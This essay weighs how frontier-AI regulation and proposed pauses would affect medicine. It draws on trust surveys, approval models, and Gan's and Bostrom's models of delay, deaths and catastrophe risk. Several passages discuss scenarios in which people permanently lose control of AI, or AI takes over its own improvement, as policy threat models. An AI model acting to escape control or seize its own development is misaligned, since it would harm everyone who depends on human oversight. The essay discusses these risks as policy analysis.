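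### How approval rules could create demand

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has studied why people trust medicines. In a 2010 article, he, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff presented a model in which approval rules can increase the use of new products, even though they slow companies down. Consumers in the model can't tell good products from bad ones before using them. When a regulator screens out many of the bad ones, consumers can reasonably expect the rest to be better, so they become more willing to try them.

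Suppose companies offer ten diagnostic tools. Five give the patient a benefit worth 10 points each, and five do harm worth 12 points each. A patient who can't tell them apart loses one point on average by using a tool, so a sensible patient refuses them all, including the good ones. Now suppose a regulator tests the tools for a year and rejects four of the bad ones. The remaining tools are worth more than six points on average, so patients accept them. Testing delays the good tools by a year, but without it nobody would have used them.

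The result changes if the bad tools are less harmful. If each does only six points of harm, the average unregulated tool is worth two points, and patients will use it without approval. The rule still protects them from bad tools, but it makes them wait a year for the good ones. Whether regulation speeds up adoption therefore depends on whether people are refusing the product now.

The regulator also has to be good at testing and reluctant to approve products for political reasons, or its approval will mean little. Current state laws on frontier AI don't provide this kind of assurance. They might prevent an accident that would damage trust, but a hospital can't treat compliance with SB 53 as evidence that a model gives good medical advice.

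### Use has grown without much trust

Surveys show rapid growth in the use of medical AI, which suggests that patients and doctors aren't refusing it. The health policy research group KFF (2026) found in June that 29% of American adults used AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. In the earlier poll, which also asked about chatbots in general, 56% of adults weren't confident that they could tell true information from false in a chatbot's answers.

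Doctors have adopted AI even faster. AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of American physicians used AI professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 72% for the same annual survey, which is still almost double the 2023 rate. It also reports a larger sample, perhaps because it includes medical students and residents.

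In the same survey, 88% of physicians said that robust checks of safety and effectiveness were critical for wider adoption. Most had already adopted AI before getting all the checks they wanted. These findings can be consistent, because doctors mainly use AI to summarize research and write up notes, and they can correct a bad summary before it harms anyone. They may well insist on stronger evidence before they let AI diagnose a patient, and nearly half strongly oppose patients using it to interpret their own scans or laboratory results.

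Patients seem to make similar distinctions. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians*, men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer trusted physicians more than AI, but most were willing to consider an AI recommendation. Those who trusted AI least were more likely to reject a recommendation to start treatment. The researchers concluded that hospitals could introduce such tools before patients fully trusted them. The men's answers were also hypothetical, and a man facing surgery might be more cautious.

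Chatbots and note-taking software resemble the less harmful tools in Carpenter's model, which people will try without approval, so waiting for trust would mostly delay their benefits. An AI system that prescribes drugs or decides on surgery without a doctor is closer to the more harmful tools that people avoid until they are approved, and a credible approval process could bring it into widespread use sooner. Payment and liability also affect what hospitals buy.

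### Do warnings of catastrophe put people off?

Accidents can cause distrust, and warnings of extinction may too. Jensen Huang and other technology executives argue that "doomers" frighten people away from useful AI.

Warnings about AI change what people believe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

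The same headlines had no consistent effect on worries about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and people remained more concerned about these harms than about catastrophe. A patient deciding whether to use a diagnostic tool is more likely to think about a wrong diagnosis or a leak of private records than about human extinction. The experiments are therefore mild evidence that catastrophe warnings don't deter everyday use. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people read a few headlines. They didn't check whether anyone later used AI less, and years of warnings might have a different effect.

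A talk can also shift opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The attendees chose to come and were already far more worried than most of the public, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary patients. Some may use AI every day despite their worry, as many AI safety researchers do.

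Warnings about AI risk don't seem to have greatly slowed doctors' use of AI. In May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Over the next three years, the share of doctors using AI roughly doubled, though it might have grown even faster without the warnings.

Investment has grown as well. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend around $650 billion that year on data centers and other capital projects, up from roughly $400 billion in 2025. Some investors may take a warning that AI could end the world as a sign that it will be powerful and profitable. Warnings may deter investment in drug discovery more than in data centers, because drug discovery start-ups need investors who will wait ten years for a return. Investors might choose another field if they worried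 that frightened voters would demand a ban within that time. To test this, researchers could ask investors why they turned down medical AI companies, and check whether funding for those companies fell behind other medical start-ups after prominent warnings.

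## A pause in frontier AI: what it would cost medicine

A pause in frontier AI would probably delay medicine more than any measure now in force, because scientists would have no substitute. A biologist shut out of Fable 5 could use GPT-Rosalind or an older Claude model, but if every leading lab stopped training at the same time, no company would have a newer model to offer.

One critic of pausing says it could lead to a billion deaths. Like all such figures, this is a forecast, because frontier AI development has never been paused.

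### The 2023 letter and the proposals of 2026

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading lab stopped. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

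In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. In August, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four ways to do this within the United States. The group calls its proposals tentative.

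| Option | Example | Likely effect on hospitals and drug companies |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | More capacity on existing models, but no better ones |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Existing models stay; better ones arrive slowly |
| Older models for AI research | Labs may automate research only with models at least nine months old | Existing models stay; better ones arrive later |
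| Cap on risk | Less than a 1% existential risk per company per month | Depends on what outside assessors conclude |

In a September essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democracies agree to limit the speed of AI progress and then seek an agreement with China. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had backed the call. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) named Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among them, but doubted that the industry should police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also says that no single lab should decide the pace. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

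Little of this has been adopted. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. On September 29, Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't address how fast labs develop. California's SB 27 and SB 11 are still bills. As of early December, there seems to be no binding limit anywhere on how fast frontier models may improve, so pauses have not yet delayed any medicine.

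Most of these proposals would also gain fairly little time. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down alone for about a year, because China would need roughly that long to catch up if American labs halted. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two". Only an international agreement could last much longer, and the AI Futures Project says it might gain decades.

### A billion deaths?

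Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that if a pause delayed major medical discoveries by a decade, it could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today. He has in mind cures for aging as well as for particular diseases.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. That is 62 million a year, or 620 million in a decade. At today's death rate, this is the most lives that a ten-year delay could lose, and it assumes AI would have prevented every death, including those from car crashes and wars. Deaths will rise as the world's population ages, so a delay in a later decade could lose closer to a billion lives, but only if medicine would otherwise have almost abolished death.

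Bostrom asks how long people alive today should wait for superintelligence if they want to live as long as possible, rather than adding up the lives lost to delay. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and they might have about 1,400 with it, because medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Some people die during each year of waiting, but safety work makes the eventual launch less likely to kill everyone.

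Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and each year of safety work would cut that risk by a tenth. Under Bostrom's basic formula, the best wait would be about eight months. Higher starting risks justify longer waits, though he finds the best wait is usually under ten years.

The formula exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, whatever their age. Worldwide, that would be about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. With a more realistic death rate, far fewer people would die during a one-year delay, and the best wait would probably be longer. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom recommended "not fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

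### From half a million lives to 30 million

Multiplying five numbers gives a rough estimate of the lives lost to a pause. Both examples below use the same death rate and a one-year pause. The percentages are guesses, chosen to show how much reasonable people could differ.

| Factor | Low example | High example | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of pause | 1 year | 1 year | 1 |
| Deaths a year | 62 million | 62 million | 1 |
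| Share that medicine from advanced AI would prevent | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Share of that progress that needs models beyond today's | 25% | 80% | 3.2 |
| Share of the delay not made up later | 40% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Lives lost | 620,000 | 30 million | 48 |

In the low example, AI leads to better drugs for several diseases, but many people still die for lack of care. (Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics cure most cases.) In the high example, AI cures most major diseases and slows aging.

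The 40% in the low example assumes that labs partly catch up after a pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a lab whose computing power doubles every six months, even while it isn't improving its models. After a 12-month pause, the lab has four times as much computing power as when it stopped, so its research goes faster. By Gan's formula, the pause then delays the last milestone by only about five months. Labs would catch up less if a pause also stopped them from buying chips.

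The biggest disagreement about the effect of a pause is over what share of deaths AI medicine would prevent. Raising that share alone to its high value would lift the low estimate from 620,000 to 3.7 million. Raising only the share that needs better models would lift it to 2 million, and raising only the share not made up would lift it to 1.6 million.

The length of the pause matters even more, and governments can choose it. If the other factors stayed the same, a ten-year pause would lead to between 6 million and 300 million more deaths. Even the high figure is less than a third of Barnett's estimate.

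Most of these deaths would come after the pause, in the years when the delayed treatments would otherwise have reached patients. Medicine could only have postponed many of them, since a person cured of cancer at 85 may die of something else at 90.

### How to cut the risk from 75% to 8%

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can limit both the danger from AI and the delay. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research, and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5%, and 45%.

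The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator caps the risk at about 1.6% per company per month and allows no milestone to be delayed by more than 12 months. At least one policy can meet both limits.

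1. For 12 months, the lab spends all its computing power on safety research, and its models don't improve.
2. By then its computing power has quadrupled. It can repeat the original 18 months of capability research using an eighth of its computing power, where it would once have needed half.
3. The other seven-eighths goes to safety research until month 30. Then the lab starts serving customers again.

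This leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe and costs customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, so the policy is harsher than the 13% loss over five years suggests. The loss is that small only because the services that follow are worth much more than those customers miss. Gan doesn't model medicine separately, but a drug company that designed molecules with a frontier model would lose access to it for two and a half years. That would disrupt medical research far more than the AI Futures Project's temporary pause, in which all computing power serves customers.

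A milder version is possible if safety research is more productive. The lab then spends seven and a half months on safety alone, and afterwards gives customers 39% of its computing power. Customers lose 4.1% of their services over five years, though they still lose about half over the first two years. The risk is again 8%.

These results depend on judgments that nobody has been able to test:

- The 75% risk comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also cites a group of forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%.
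- Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is also based on the AI Futures Project's example. The 8% figure for the stricter policy assumes 69% of that productivity. Below 57%, no policy could keep both promises.
- Lessons from today's models have to keep working on much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value along the way, the stricter policy would need safety research to be more productive than Gan's starting assumption.
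- The lab obeys the rules, its computing power keeps doubling every six months, and the danger ends once AI beats the top experts.

The model is therefore more useful for showing what a regulator would need to know than for predicting the risk.

### Who gives up the computing power

Safety research can expand without delaying new models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes taking the extra computing power from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, new models arrive on time, but people get less use of the current ones. In one example, customers lose 11.5% of their services over 18 months, or about two months' worth, and the risk falls from 75% to 51%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point for the same loss of service.

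Hospitals might face higher prices or tighter usage limits if the computing power came from existing AI services, but the next generation of models would arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research would protect today's tools but make patients wait longer for treatments that need better ones.

Promises to divert computing power are hard to rely on. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible. Auditors could also struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project wants labs to publish the results of the work they count as safety research.

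Gan's model of competing labs gives a much longer delay, of more than four years. Three labs racing one another get through the same period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common limit on research. That limit is set to serve the labs' joint interests, and the calculation leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so it isn't an estimate of the best speed for society. If only one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less. That makes the lab's slowdown less useful for safety, but patients would also lose less.

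### What medicine could do in the meantime

Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during most of the proposed pauses. They might even use them more, because customers would receive at least 70% of computing power under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, compared with 45% in Gan's full-speed example. Specialized tools such as Evo 2 could also keep improving if the rules covered only frontier models.

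Today's models can't always do the work of better ones. If a six-month pause had begun in May 2026, Anthropic could not have finished any frontier model still in training. Any delay to Mythos 5 would have postponed a roughly tenfold speed-up in parts of the company's drug design. A pause also holds medicine back more if each new model brings a large improvement.

The length of clinical trials weakens the case that a pause would cause many deaths soon. Bostrom, who wants superintelligence fairly quickly, doubts that AI just short of it would cut death rates fast, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach patients worldwide.

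As with the block on Fable 5, the delay would depend on whether a company already had molecules waiting for trials. A one-year pause would most likely cause a delay of weeks or months for companies with a backlog, and of up to a year for diseases where nobody yet knows what to test.

A pause by the United States alone would also harm patients less once Chinese labs caught up, because scientists could then use Chinese models if their governments and employers allowed it. But China's progress would also make the pause less effective at preventing a catastrophe.

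### When moving faster would bring less medicine

A catastrophe could end medical progress, so a delay that prevents one can lead to more medical progress overall. Suppose AI medicine would save lives at a steady rate for 40 years. A one-year delay would lose a fortieth of that benefit, while a catastrophe at the start would lose all of it. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 2.5 percentage points, even without counting the people a catastrophe would kill.

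Gan's 67-point reduction would easily pass that test. If the risk started at only 5%, a one-year pause would have to cut it by about half. A ten-year pause is much harder to justify in this way because it would lose a quarter of the 40 years of benefits. Even if it removed the risk completely, it would bring more medicine overall only if the original risk was above 25%.

Barnett replies that more time doesn't guarantee more safety, because people may not use it well. Gan's model supports part of this objection. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares much like those the AI Futures Project proposes would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because labs would spend longer running dangerous models. Limiting AI research to older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

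Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Research could move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. A temporary pause could become a permanent ban, and patients would never get the delayed treatments. Labs could also build up so much unused computing power that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended, though the same growth in computing power would let medicine make up for lost time.

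The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system, so he favors moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. The AI Futures Project would slow AI development sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. Some of them would start slowing it now. If Bostrom is right about how researchers learn, an early pause would make patients wait longer for the same gain in safety.
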